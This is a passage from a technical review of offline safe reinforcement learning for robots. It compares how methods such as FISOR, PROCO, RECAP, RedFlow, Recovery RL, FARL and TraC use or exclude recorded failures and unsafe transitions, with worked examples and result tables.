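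PROCO as tested is also not quite a safe-only method, because it uses 100 unsafe transitions to help correct the program, though it never trains a policy on them. When Xue and colleagues skipped checking the program against both the safe and the unsafe data, the number of safe tasks fell from 15 to 8. This doesn't show how much the unsafe transitions contributed on their own.

Unsafe examples can reveal details that the written rule omits. One walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34. A language model wrote a program that labelled a speed safe only if it was more than 5 percent below the limit, yet the program missed 2 of the 100 violations. The log records the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can exceed the limit during the step. Someone with only the written rule and a safe log would have had no reason to suspect this.

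When Xue and colleagues restored between 10 and 100 percent of the deleted unsafe data, PROCO's reward stayed about the same and its safety cost rose moderately. With 10 percent restored, FISOR with PROCO was safe on 11 tasks instead of 15, and the count was the same for three different random selections of the data. Xue and colleagues suggest that the policy was imitating some of the unsafe actions, since FISOR learns by a weighted form of cloning. If so, recorded violations should be used to estimate danger but left out of the examples the policy copies.

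Restoring 10 percent of the unsafe data lowered the average cost of FISOR without PROCO from 107 to about 69, but FISOR was still safe on only one or two tasks. PROCO remained much safer until all the unsafe data were restored. FISOR without PROCO then earned more reward but had more violations.

PROCO also needs a rule that a program can check from the robot's measurements. It does not work with camera images, and Xue and colleagues say that having a vision-language model judge every image would take too many resources. A human expert could write the program instead of a language model, but the same restriction would apply.

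Experts sometimes avoid a danger that nobody can define precisely, such as driving too close to the car in front. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) presents a method for learning from their demonstrations. The method infers which states are safe, labels simulated trips accordingly and trains a safety filter, which corrects a controller's actions when they would leave the safe region. In four environments, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. But the method assumes that the experts stayed safe without help. If nurses had to keep catching the robot, its recorded states would include some from which it could not have avoided failure alone, and the method could learn to allow them.

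*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) trains a filter that blocks unsafe states. It also blocks unfamiliar states, because the filter itself would be unreliable in them. FISOR, LSPC and CAPS largely lack this pessimism about unfamiliar states.

### Do these results contradict the safety theorem?

According to the survival-instinct theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will be safe if its data are safe, even when the environment has infeasible states. Every path from an infeasible state eventually leads to a violation, and a safe-only log contains no violations, so a policy that stays within such a log forever can never enter an infeasible state. The failures in Xue and colleagues' experiments show that the methods they tested did not stay within the data, so it is worth checking which of the theorem's conditions those methods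 did not meet.

One obvious difference is that Xue and colleagues tested none of the methods that the theorem covers, such as ATAC and PSPI. FISOR, LSPC and CAPS favour recorded actions at each step, which is not enough to keep a robot in situations covered by the data for a whole trip. Li, Misra and colleagues note that behaviour cloning would need complete trips, without interventions or time limits, to avoid this problem.

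FISOR and CAPS also estimate values using the method from IQL, which is less pessimistic than ATAC. With all rewards set to zero on the medium hopper data, IQL kept the robot upright for 539 steps on average and ATAC for 1,000.

Some forms of caution did not help. Xue and colleagues also tested CCAC, which estimates value conservatively, and its average cost of 126 was the highest in their main comparison. It was safe on three tasks, but its reward on each was no better than that of the worst run in the data.

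Another difference is that Li, Misra and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism for each task in the simulator, whereas Xue and colleagues mostly kept each method's default settings.

The largest difference may be the definition of "safe". Li, Misra and colleagues allowed a total cost of 34.29 per run, compared with 10 for Xue and colleagues. The studies have 12 navigation tasks in common, and converting their results to total costs gives a rough comparison:

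| Method | Average cost per run | Tasks within 34.29 | Tasks within 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 36 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 |
| PSPI | 37 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.21 |
| CAPS | 38 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour cloning | 42 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 |
| LSPC | 44 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.24 |
| FISOR | 118 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.52 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 8 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0.09 |

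On a common scale, the provably pessimistic methods had about the same average cost and reward as CAPS and behaviour cloning, and by the stricter standard they were not safe on any task. Much of the contrast between "safe on 9 of 16" and "safe on 0 of 17" therefore comes from the cost limit rather than the algorithms.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATAC and PSPI. Li, Misra and colleagues selected their policies for the looser limit, and might have found safer ones by searching for policies within the limit of 10. The studies also filtered the data separately, so small differences in the table mean little.

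Both studies deleted violations from simulated logs instead of including real interventions. This leaves a gap where a nurse's intervention would appear, and neither study reports how the coding of that gap affects the results.

None of these studies tests the theorem and PROCO under the same conditions. Neither paper compares ATAC or PSPI with FISOR and PROCO on the same filtered logs, and the MoViL comparison uses data that include violations. A fair test would use the same safe-only logs and cost limit for all of these methods, and fix the degree of pessimism before any policy runs in the simulator. It would also include trips that someone interrupted, coded in each of the four ways.

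## Do failed attempts in the data make a policy better at its task?

Task failures such as missed grasps are safe enough to record in large numbers, as the TriFinger project did, so researchers can compare policies trained with and without them. The published results seem to conflict. On some simulated drawer tasks, switching from expert recordings to noisier ones that include failures raised success from at most 52 percent to at least 85 percent. In a recent simulated benchmark, adding failed attempts made no clear difference. On a real towel-folding task, copying recordings that contained failures cut success from 40 percent to zero. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the data also show a better action for the same situation and whether the training method can distinguish the two.

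### Critical states

Early studies disagreed about whether offline reinforcement learning has any advantage over cloning the operator, which is simpler, when the recordings are already good. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) argues that the advantage depends partly on how many *critical states* a task has, meaning states in which only a few actions lead to success. Dozens of steering angles will get the tray robot across the hospital lobby to the lift, but the states at the lift door are critical because only a narrow range of angles will clear the frame.

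Formally, a state is non-critical if it has a large set of good actions, each worth at most ε/H less than the best one, while all other actions are worse by a larger amount, Δ. H is the task horizon, roughly the number of steps in an attempt, so a robot that picks a good action at every step loses at most about ε in total.

Cloning has to reproduce the operator's mix of steering angles in the lobby, although most differences between the angles don't matter. A method that uses rewards can learn any good angle. Kumar and colleagues prove that one such method does at least as well as cloning, up to constant factors, if an attempt contains about one critical step on average. However, their proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state some minimum number of times, which would not be true of a careful expert's log.

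Their argument also relies on mistakes being reversible. They point out that a robot arm can approach an object in many ways because it can usually undo its actions unless the object breaks. Their counterexample is a walk along a cliff edge, where every state is critical because one wrong step anywhere ends in a fall. Tasks with a risk of catastrophe may be more like the cliff walk than the lobby example.

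### Why noisy recordings can beat perfect ones

Kumar and colleagues measure how well the data match the best policy with a number C*. It is the smallest number such that the best policy never uses an action in a state more than C* times as often as the data contain it. If the best policy produced the data, C* is 1. For tasks in which an attempt earns at most 1 point in total, the bounds on the reward lost are, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

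cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

pessimistic learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

where S is the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. The term SH/N reflects the chance of reaching a state that nobody recorded, which builds up over H steps. It grows with H and not with H², as in the earlier bound on a cloned policy's mistakes, because an attempt can lose no more than its single point.

Cloning's first term comes from copying an imperfect operator, and more data don't reduce it. Suppose H is 100, there are 1,000 states and C* is 1.01, so the data are almost perfect. With a million recorded steps, the formulas give 0.60 for cloning and 0.42 for pessimistic learning. With 100 million steps, they give 0.50 and 0.03. But if C* is exactly 1, the first term disappears, and no algorithm has a better worst case than cloning.

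Noisy data can improve on this if they thoroughly cover the best policy's route. Any state-action pair that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's experience must make up at least b of the data. If b is 0.001 and H is 100, a pair that accounts for 0.001 percent of the best policy's experience must account for at least 0.1 percent of the data. An expert who sometimes acts at random may produce such data, because the random actions lead to nearby states and the expert then has to continue from there.

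Under this condition, the error can grow with √H, whereas the error from cloning an expert grows with H. The square root arises because an attempt that scores between 0 and 1 has a limited total variance. If that variance is spread evenly over H steps, each step has a variance of about 1/H and a typical error proportional to 1/√H. Adding up H such errors gives H × 1/√H = √H. A task 100 times longer therefore has an error bound 10 times larger, instead of 100 times larger.

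This result describes only how the error grows. To obtain it, Kumar and colleagues set b to about √H/N, which makes the bound about √H. An attempt can lose at most 1 point, so the bound guarantees nothing about the success rate on a particular task, and the experiments are more informative.

Discarding bad attempts does not achieve the same result. Filtered cloning, which copies only the attempts with the highest rewards, avoids many bad examples. But it has less data to learn from, and its error bound still grows with H.

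### How much came from the data?

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on three simulated drawer tasks from the COG project, using conservative Q-learning. The expert data came from scripted controllers, and the noisy data included failed attempts by noisier versions of those controllers. Both datasets were the same size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Q-learning, expert data, untuned | Q-learning, expert data, tuned | Q-learning, noisy data |
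|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The headline comparison, between cloning on expert data and Q-learning on noisy data, changes both the algorithm and the data. The results for tuned Q-learning on expert data help to separate the two effects. On average, switching from cloning to Q-learning added 20 points and switching from expert to noisy data added another 48, so most of the gain came from the data. The tuning used only the recordings, with no trial runs. Without tuning, Q-learning did no better than cloning on average.

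The algorithm's advantage on expert data did not extend to every task. On human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, tuned Q-learning and cloning scored within about 7 points of each other on all four tasks. In a large maze, cloning succeeded about 5 percent of the time and tuned Q-learning never succeeded.

The experiment also doesn't show that the failures themselves caused the improvement. Noise produces failed attempts, but it also produces successful attempts that leave the usual route and return to it. Separating these effects would require a dataset with the same noise and only the successful attempts.

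### RECAP: demonstrations, practice and corrections

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to large robot policies. It describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence for training vision-language-action models. The company first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, the model then learned from further demonstrations and practised. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake.

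A second network learns to value situations. Each step has a reward of −1, a successful ending has 0, and a failed ending has a large penalty. The value of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left until success, and much lower if failure is likely. RECAP rates an action by its *advantage*:

advantage = rewards over the next n steps + value afterwards − value before.

Suppose an espresso-making robot is in a situation with a value of −100, and ten steps later the value is −85. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot took ten steps and reduced the expected number remaining by fifteen. If the robot instead drops the handle that holds the ground coffee and the value falls to −400, the advantage is −310.

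The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a line of text stating whether its advantage is positive or negative. During use, the policy always receives the positive label. The dropped handle therefore affects what the policy does under the negative label, and training does not encourage the policy to repeat it under the positive one. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the operator acted well.

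The practice data more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso making and a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90 percent on every main task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Two of the experiments used no corrections. In a T-shirt and shorts task, two rounds of 300 attempts increased successful completions per hour by 50 percent. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. A policy can thus learn to avoid a specific mistake using only its own successes and failures.

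These results don't isolate the effect of the failures either, because the practice data also include successful attempts, some faster than the demonstrations. A comparison with advantage-weighted regression is some evidence that the failures help. That method learned from the same recordings but gave bad actions little weight, which is similar to filtering them out. It achieved a reasonable success rate on the T-shirt and shorts task but worked much more slowly. RECAP is also only partly offline. Each round of training uses a fixed dataset, but the robot collects new attempts between rounds, so the data include the mistakes it currently makes.

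### RedFlow: finding a better action for the same moment

A failed attempt shows what went wrong, but usually not what the robot should have done. *RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches other attempts for the answer. The method divides each recording into short sequences of actions and groups those in which the robot had made similar progress and held its arms in a similar position. A sequence gets a higher quality score if progress increased around it and if the whole attempt succeeded.

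Training on a low-quality sequence pushes the policy away from the recorded actions and towards a weighted average of better actions from the same group. If the group contains no better actions, training only pushes the policy away from the recorded ones.

Yan and colleagues tested RedFlow on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 1,536 attempts by the original policy for each group of ten tasks. Average success rose from 56.2 to 68.2 percent, while the best alternative offline method reached 62.3 percent. On three real-robot tasks, with 100 trials each, average success rose from 56.7 to 74.7 percent.

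They also removed parts of the data and the method on three of the four groups of tasks, where the original policy averaged 57.9 percent:

| Version of RedFlow | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.5% |
| Without low-quality attempts | 68.0% |
| Without high-quality attempts | 62.4% |
| Without the pull towards better actions | 63.5% |
| Without the push away from bad actions | 68.8% |
| Without either | 65.7% |

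The low-quality attempts added 4.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the high-quality ones, though some of each gain may have come from having more data. The push without the pull did 2.2 points worse than using neither, but the push added 3.7 points once the policy had better actions to move towards.

The matching ignores the positions of objects, so an action that worked for a cup on the left may become the suggested correction for a cup on the right.

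### FailPoint-X: what the failed attempts add to the recoveries

FailPoint-X, by Li and colleagues, separates recordings of the robot's failed attempts from recordings of a person's successful recoveries from them. Other studies often combine the two. Its vision-language-action model had already learned from 2,520 demonstrations of simulated household tasks. The researchers collected 629 of the model's natural failures, set aside 384 for testing, and used most of the others to collect recoveries.

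For each training failure, one person marked the period when things began to go wrong. The simulator then restored ten randomly chosen moments from that period, and the same person took control and finished the task from each one. Training used 2,320 of these recoveries, from 232 failures.

Li and colleagues then trained the model in several ways, each with the same number of updates. As a control, one version continued training on only the old demonstrations, because extra training alone might have improved the model. The value-based versions used a form of IQL, and one of them also learned from the failed attempts. A recovery ended with a reward of 1 and a failed attempt with −1.

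In the table, "recovery" is the success rate when the model restarts in the middle of a failure it has not trained on, at the three easiest of the five difficulty levels. "Normal start" is the success rate from the beginning of a task, at all five levels. In both cases, the model has 1,200 steps, or one minute.

| Additional training | Recovery | Normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
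| More training on demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Cloning recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Cloning recoveries and demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Value-based, recoveries only | 48.9% | 11.2% |
| Value-based, recoveries and failed attempts | 53.5% | 19.7% |

Cloning the recoveries improved recovery by 29.4 points over the demonstration-only control, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 45 points. Across the ten task families, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 74. The version that also used failed attempts scored another 1.5 points higher, but the interval ran from −2.2 to 5.1, so Li and colleagues did not establish any additional benefit.

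This was a weak test of whether the failed attempts help, because 94.7 percent of the examples from which the policy learned its actions came from recoveries. The value estimates also appear to have been poor. The method should have given more weight to the recoveries than to the actions around the failures, but it gave the failure actions 3.7 times as much weight on average. When the researchers had the cloned policy propose 32 actions and used the value estimates to choose among them, the recovery rate fell from 52.1 to 40.7 percent, although the effect varied too much between tasks to be conclusive.

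The failed attempts looked more useful in an exploratory comparison within the value-based method, where adding them to the recoveries raised recovery by 4.6 points (interval 1.0 to 11.4). This gain may mostly have made up for the weakness of that method, which did slightly worse than cloning when both used only recoveries.

The same training, which cloned recoveries, lowered the robot's success from a normal start by 30 points. This was partly because the operator used a 3D joystick that moved the arm slowly. The policy learned those slow movements, so many attempts ran out of time. Of its 61 successes, 59 took more than 1.1 times as long as an average demonstration.

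Mixing in the old demonstrations reduced the loss to 16.5 points. But with a stricter time limit of 1.1 times the average demonstration length, the mixture lost 30.9 points, almost as much as the 33.2 points lost by cloning recoveries alone. The study used one starting model, one operator and one training run per method, so other combinations might do better or worse.

### Why the results differ

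Part of the explanation is that recordings described as failures contain different information. Kumar and colleagues' noisy data could show both a deviation and how to recover from it. Li and colleagues' recoveries start from a mistake the robot really makes and show how to recover. A failed attempt on its own shows only the mistake, so a policy needs another source for the right action. RedFlow takes that action from other attempts at a similar moment. This may be why failures helped in RedFlow but did little in FailPoint-X, where the recoveries already supplied the right actions.

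The training method also has to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real two-armed robot folding towels. Each recovery recording began with the robot's mistake and ended with a person's correction. The table gives success rates for trials without outside disturbance.

| Training data | Labels for good and bad actions | Success |
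|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | No | 40% |
| With complete recovery recordings | No | 0% |
| With only the corrections | No | 40% |
| Full mixture with four times as many recoveries | No | 20% |
| Full mixture with four times as many recoveries | Yes | 70% |

Without labels, cloning copies the mistakes too. The last two rows use the same data, starting model and amount of training, so the labels probably caused the 50-point difference. Each result appears to come from only ten trials, but the gap was the same when a person disturbed the robot: 20 percent success without labels and 70 percent with them.

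The labels also needed enough data to help. With 50 recoveries per task, the policy trained on the labelled mixture averaged 30 percent success across four disturbed tasks, compared with 37.5 percent for the policy trained on demonstrations and corrections alone. Liufu and colleagues also tried RECAP's way of labelling actions on two tasks, with 100 recoveries per task, and it did about as well as their own. The exact scheme may therefore matter less than having labels.

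Crude labels can make a policy worse. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on four simulated tasks and added a note to each instruction stating whether the attempt had succeeded. Average success fell from 49.5 to 40.75 percent. Such a note marks every action in a failed attempt as bad, including good ones before the mistake. Labelling short stretches separately gave 46 percent, still below the original 49.5. RECAP's labels may have worked better because its model had already been trained with them throughout a much larger run.

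FailPatch leaves the original policy unchanged and adds small correction modules. The demonstrations determine which actions the modules can produce, while the successful and failed attempts show when to switch them on. FailPatch reached 60.5 percent, compared with 49.25 percent when it learned only from demonstrations.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also trains the robot's basic motor skills without the failures. It uses both failed and successful human attempts to train a planner that estimates which sequence of subtasks is likely to succeed. In both designs, the failures influence when or whether the robot does something, but the policy never copies the failed movements.

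The results also depend on what each study measured. In FailPoint-X, recoveries helped a great deal when the test began in the middle of a failure, but hurt when it began normally. RePO-VLA found no such conflict. On its four real tasks, adding corrections to the demonstrations raised the success rate on ordinary attempts from 25 to 42.5 percent. RePO-VLA had one recovery for every four demonstrations, whereas the FailPoint-X mixture sampled both equally often, and slower recoveries may have caused part of the loss in FailPoint-X. A developer would therefore want to test both ordinary attempts and recoveries before adding such data.

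### Why catastrophes are a different case

None of these experiments included a catastrophe, so they can't show that recordings of catastrophes are needed in the data or that they would be useless.

The theory of noisy data doesn't require catastrophic failures. Its coverage condition concerns only the states and actions that the best policy uses, which don't include driving a tray robot down a staircase. The data need good coverage of the route past the stairs, including small deviations from which the robot can return. The theory also assumes that an attempt can lose at most one point, so a missed delivery and a fatal accident can count the same. Recorded failures may still be useful as warnings about danger, but that is separate from improving success at a task.

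The largest gain in FailPoint-X came from what people did after the robot made a mistake. Someone can demonstrate what to do next after the robot drops a cup, but once a patient has fallen down the stairs, the robot can no longer prevent the injury. The useful demonstration has to begin earlier, as with the human corrections in RECAP. Amin and colleagues describe these corrections as a way to show the policy how to avoid catastrophic failures.

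## How can recorded failures teach an agent what to avoid?

A robot can learn from recorded accidents which situations lead to harm. Engineers usually use the records to train a *safety critic*, a model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. When the estimate for a proposed action is too high, the robot chooses a different one.

### How a safety critic works

Training starts by labelling each recorded state with its cost c, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic then learns a risk for each state and action from single recorded steps:

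Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk Q_risk(s′, a′), on average over the next state s′ and the next action a′.

The risk is 1 if the state already breaks the rule. Otherwise, it is the risk at the next step multiplied by a discount, γ_risk. If the discount is 1 and trips end at the first violation, the risk is the probability that the robot will ever break the rule.

Suppose the tray robot is at point A, near the top of a staircase. One move forward takes it to B, another to C, and a third sends it down the stairs. The discount is 0.8, and the robot may not take any action with a risk above 0.3. The risk of moving forward depends on what the robot would do afterwards:

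| Move | Robot always continues forward | Robot turns back half the time | Robot always turns back at the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Forward from B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0 |
| Forward from A | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 | 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.13 | 0 |

If the robot always continues, the recorded fall makes all three moves too risky, although A, B and C are harmless. If the robot turns back half the time, the average risk at C is only 0.4, so moving forward from B has a risk of 0.32. The rule then blocks the moves from B and C but allows the one from A.

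The discount and the threshold together determine how early the robot reacts. With these values, a robot certain to fall reacts at most five steps ahead, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26. That is too late for the earlier tray robot, which needs a metre to stop. At 1 metre per second and ten steps a second, it has to start braking ten steps from the wall, which requires a discount of at least 0.89.

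### Recovery RL

Several later methods extend the design in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). A task policy pursues reward without considering safety. When it proposes an action whose risk, as estimated by a critic, exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and chooses an action with a low estimated risk. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations. Only this preparation is offline. The robot then learns its task by practising, while the critic and the recovery policy keep learning.

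The task policy also has to learn from these takeovers. If its training data contained the recovery action, it would never learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the actual result. Without this change, the robot rarely completed its task.

Simple controllers produced the violations. In the navigation tasks, the robot started at random positions and a controller steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the two block tasks, a controller guided a gripper towards a red block and added random noise to its movements when it got close, so it often knocked blocks over.

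| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Obstacle avoidance on a physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

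These violations were mild. In Object Extraction, tilting any block by 15 degrees counted as one. The physical robot was a surgical research arm that had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

The main measure was successes during practice divided by violations, with 1 added to each count. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method. On the physical robot it was about 3 times as high, but that test compared it with only two other methods and used three runs per method.

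Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so these comparisons mainly support having a separate recovery policy. The evidence for using the recorded data comes from another test on Object Extraction, where the robot did much worse without any pretraining. But that test removed the safe steps along with the violations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the failures.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when violations happened. In Object Extraction, it was in control for at least 95 percent of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed to escape, perhaps because the recovery policy took over too late. On the physical robot, it was in control for none of them, so the critic had missed the danger. More recorded violations might help the critic on the physical robot, but in Object Extraction the robot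 also needs examples of successful escapes, or an earlier takeover.

Earlier takeovers require a higher discount or a lower threshold. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a discount gives so many states high risk estimates that the critic can barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. With the settings they chose, a robot bound to break the rule would react two to eight steps ahead, depending on the task.

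### Whose risk should the critic estimate?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that Recovery RL is too cautious because its critic estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy. Before practice, that policy is untrained and would blunder into almost anything. They compare it to a learner driver who keeps leaving a narrow road and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, when an instructor could have steered the car back. (Thananjeyan and colleagues define the risk for both policies together, but the recovery policy is also imperfect early on.)

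Their alternative estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. The last column of the staircase example shows these estimates, and only the move from C is too risky. They prove that, with the right threshold, this method keeps the robot out of infeasible states. The proof assumes that the estimates are exact, actions have predictable results, and every infeasible state leads to a violation within a known number of steps.

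The change makes safety depend more on the recovery policy. If the robot often fails to turn back at C, a critic based on the assumption that it will turn back allows actions that are too risky. Such failures are a practical concern, since nearly all the violations in Object Extraction happened during attempted recoveries.

Zhang and colleagues' critic avoids estimating the risk of actions that aren't in the data, but their recovery policy may try one if every recorded action in that situation is dangerous. They allow this because the recorded actions will probably fail and an untried one might work. The tray robot could then brake hard for a child even if the log contained no hard braking, although it might not choose to brake.

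### FARL: predicting the next few steps

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts Recovery RL to robots that have already learned a task from demonstrations and then improve by practising. Its method, FARL, replaces the simple critic with a world model, which learns to predict the results of the robot's actions. Before each action, the world model simulates the task policy's next few steps and adds up the predicted violations, giving less weight to later ones. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

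The system's three parts learn from different recordings. The task policy learns from successful demonstrations, and the recovery policy learns from demonstrations of escaping near-failures. The world model learns from both the successful demonstrations and recorded failures. The failures therefore affect when the robot changes course, but neither policy imitates them. During practice, the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed.

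Li, Lei and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks, to test FARL. The robot has to push a puck without losing it over an edge, kick a ball without sending it out of bounds, push a fragile object round a wall, or push an object past a vase. For each task they used 20 successful demonstrations, 120 recoveries, and 20,000 to 200,000 steps of failure data. They produced the failures by adding noise to the pretrained policy, so that the recordings would resemble the mistakes the robot was likely to make.

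Over a million steps of practice, FARL had 43.6 percent fewer episodes with a failure than the same kind of training without failure avoidance. The next table compares FARL with a version that used Recovery RL's critic.

| Task | Failed episodes, FARL | Failed episodes, Recovery RL's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing within bounds | 951 | 1,251 |
| Football within bounds | 879 | 1,687 |
| Pushing a fragile object round a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
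| Pushing past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The world model helped most in the rolling-ball task. In the vase task, the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Even with FARL, the robot failed hundreds or thousands of times on every task. The reduction in failures is useful if each failure means fetching a puck, but it would be far too small if each one injured somebody.

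An operator spent 10 to 20 minutes on each type of demonstration for a real robot arm. Some demonstrations steered the arm into failures it was likely to meet on its own. Across 50 practice episodes per task, FARL reduced failures by 73.1 percent on average. Staging the failures risked little damage because the "fragile" object was only assumed to be fragile, and the moving obstacle in another task was a decorative flower.

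Li, Lei and colleagues also report an 11.3 percent improvement in performance on the real robot. That figure matches FARL's average gain over its own starting score. By the same calculation, the version without failure avoidance gained 15.0 percent, though from lower starting scores. FARL finished with a higher score than that version on two of the three tasks and a slightly lower score on the third. The real-robot results therefore give stronger support to the claim that FARL prevents failures than to the claim that it speeds up learning.

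### Benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe runs

Recovery RL and FARL still let the robot practise, but fully offline methods have to learn both the task and its dangers from one dataset. Researchers commonly test these offline methods on DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL contains more than 75,000 simulated runs from 38 tasks, including the button, goal, push and circle tasks of the earlier safe-only experiments. Other tasks involve drones, self-driving cars and robots that run.

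Liu and colleagues trained policies with several algorithms under different cost limits to get a mixture of runs. Strict limits tend to produce cautious runs, while loose limits tend to produce faster runs with more violations. They plotted every run by its total reward and total cost, and deleted many runs from crowded parts of the plot. The final mixture is more varied than the original collection and has a far higher proportion of violations than most real robot logs.

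Comparing two versions of behaviour cloning shows how unsafe runs affect a learner that imitates everything. The table gives averages over all 38 tasks, as reported in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025). The last row is TraC, the paper's own method. A cost of 1 is at the limit, and each score is averaged over three different limits.

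| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive driving: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Cloning only safe runs | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |

Cloning all the runs led to two to three times the permitted cost. Cloning only the safe runs kept the average cost within the limit but cut the reward by a fifth to more than half. An engineer who can only clone therefore has good reason to delete the failures.

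An agent that learns from recorded costs can still act unsafely or perform poorly. CPQ, a method that penalises the estimated value of unsafe actions, incurred about ten times the permitted cost on some button tasks. On the driving tasks it incurred almost no cost, but it earned less reward than the worst run used to set the scale. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the estimated cost. Underestimating the cost removes the penalty, while overestimating it makes almost every action look unacceptable.

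Recent methods do much better. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents FOCAL, which stayed within the cost limit on every DSRL task in its evaluation and earned rewards that matched or exceeded those of competing methods. An algorithm can therefore train on a dataset full of unsafe runs without reproducing their costs.

### Keeping failures out of the examples to imitate

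Like FISOR, FOCAL pursues reward in feasible states and tries to limit the violation in infeasible ones, while staying close to the recorded actions. When training the policy, it leaves out the steps that contain the mistake, in which the robot was in a feasible state and took an action that led to danger. It still uses them to train its estimates of danger, but the policy never imitates them.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*. They divide the log into runs that reached the goal and runs that ended in a collision. They use both to train the value estimates, but the policy learns actions only from the successful runs.

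The collisions can still change the policy because the method, a form of IQL, weights each successful action it copies by exp(A), where A is the action's estimated advantage. Suppose one successful run saved time by cutting close to a corner, an action with an advantage of 0.5 and a weight of 1.65. If other runs cut the same corner and crashed, the estimated value of being there falls. The advantage might drop to −0.5 and the weight to 0.61, so the policy would learn more from runs that took the corner wide. However, it could not learn an evasive manoeuvre that no successful run contains.

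Wang and colleagues collected 200,000 steps in a simulated room, with nine steps from successful runs for every one from a collision run. They then tested four ways of using the data in that room and two others:

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning successful runs | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| IQL on successful runs | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| IQL on all runs, mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
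| IQL with collisions used only for the value estimates | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing in the collisions did worst and separating them did best, which fits the argument. But the separated version's collision rate was only 1.4 percentage points lower than that of IQL without collision data, and the ranges across repeated runs overlap. The separated version also reduced the collisions' share of each training batch for the value estimates to 1.5 percent, so its advantage over plain mixing may partly come from training on fewer collisions. In a few tests on two real robots, it was the only version that neither collided nor got stuck.

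TraC does let the policy learn directly from failures, by making the recorded actions less likely. It treats the safe runs with the highest rewards as desirable. All unsafe runs are undesirable, and so are the safe runs with the lowest rewards. It then gives each run a score:

score = sum over steps of γᵗ α log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

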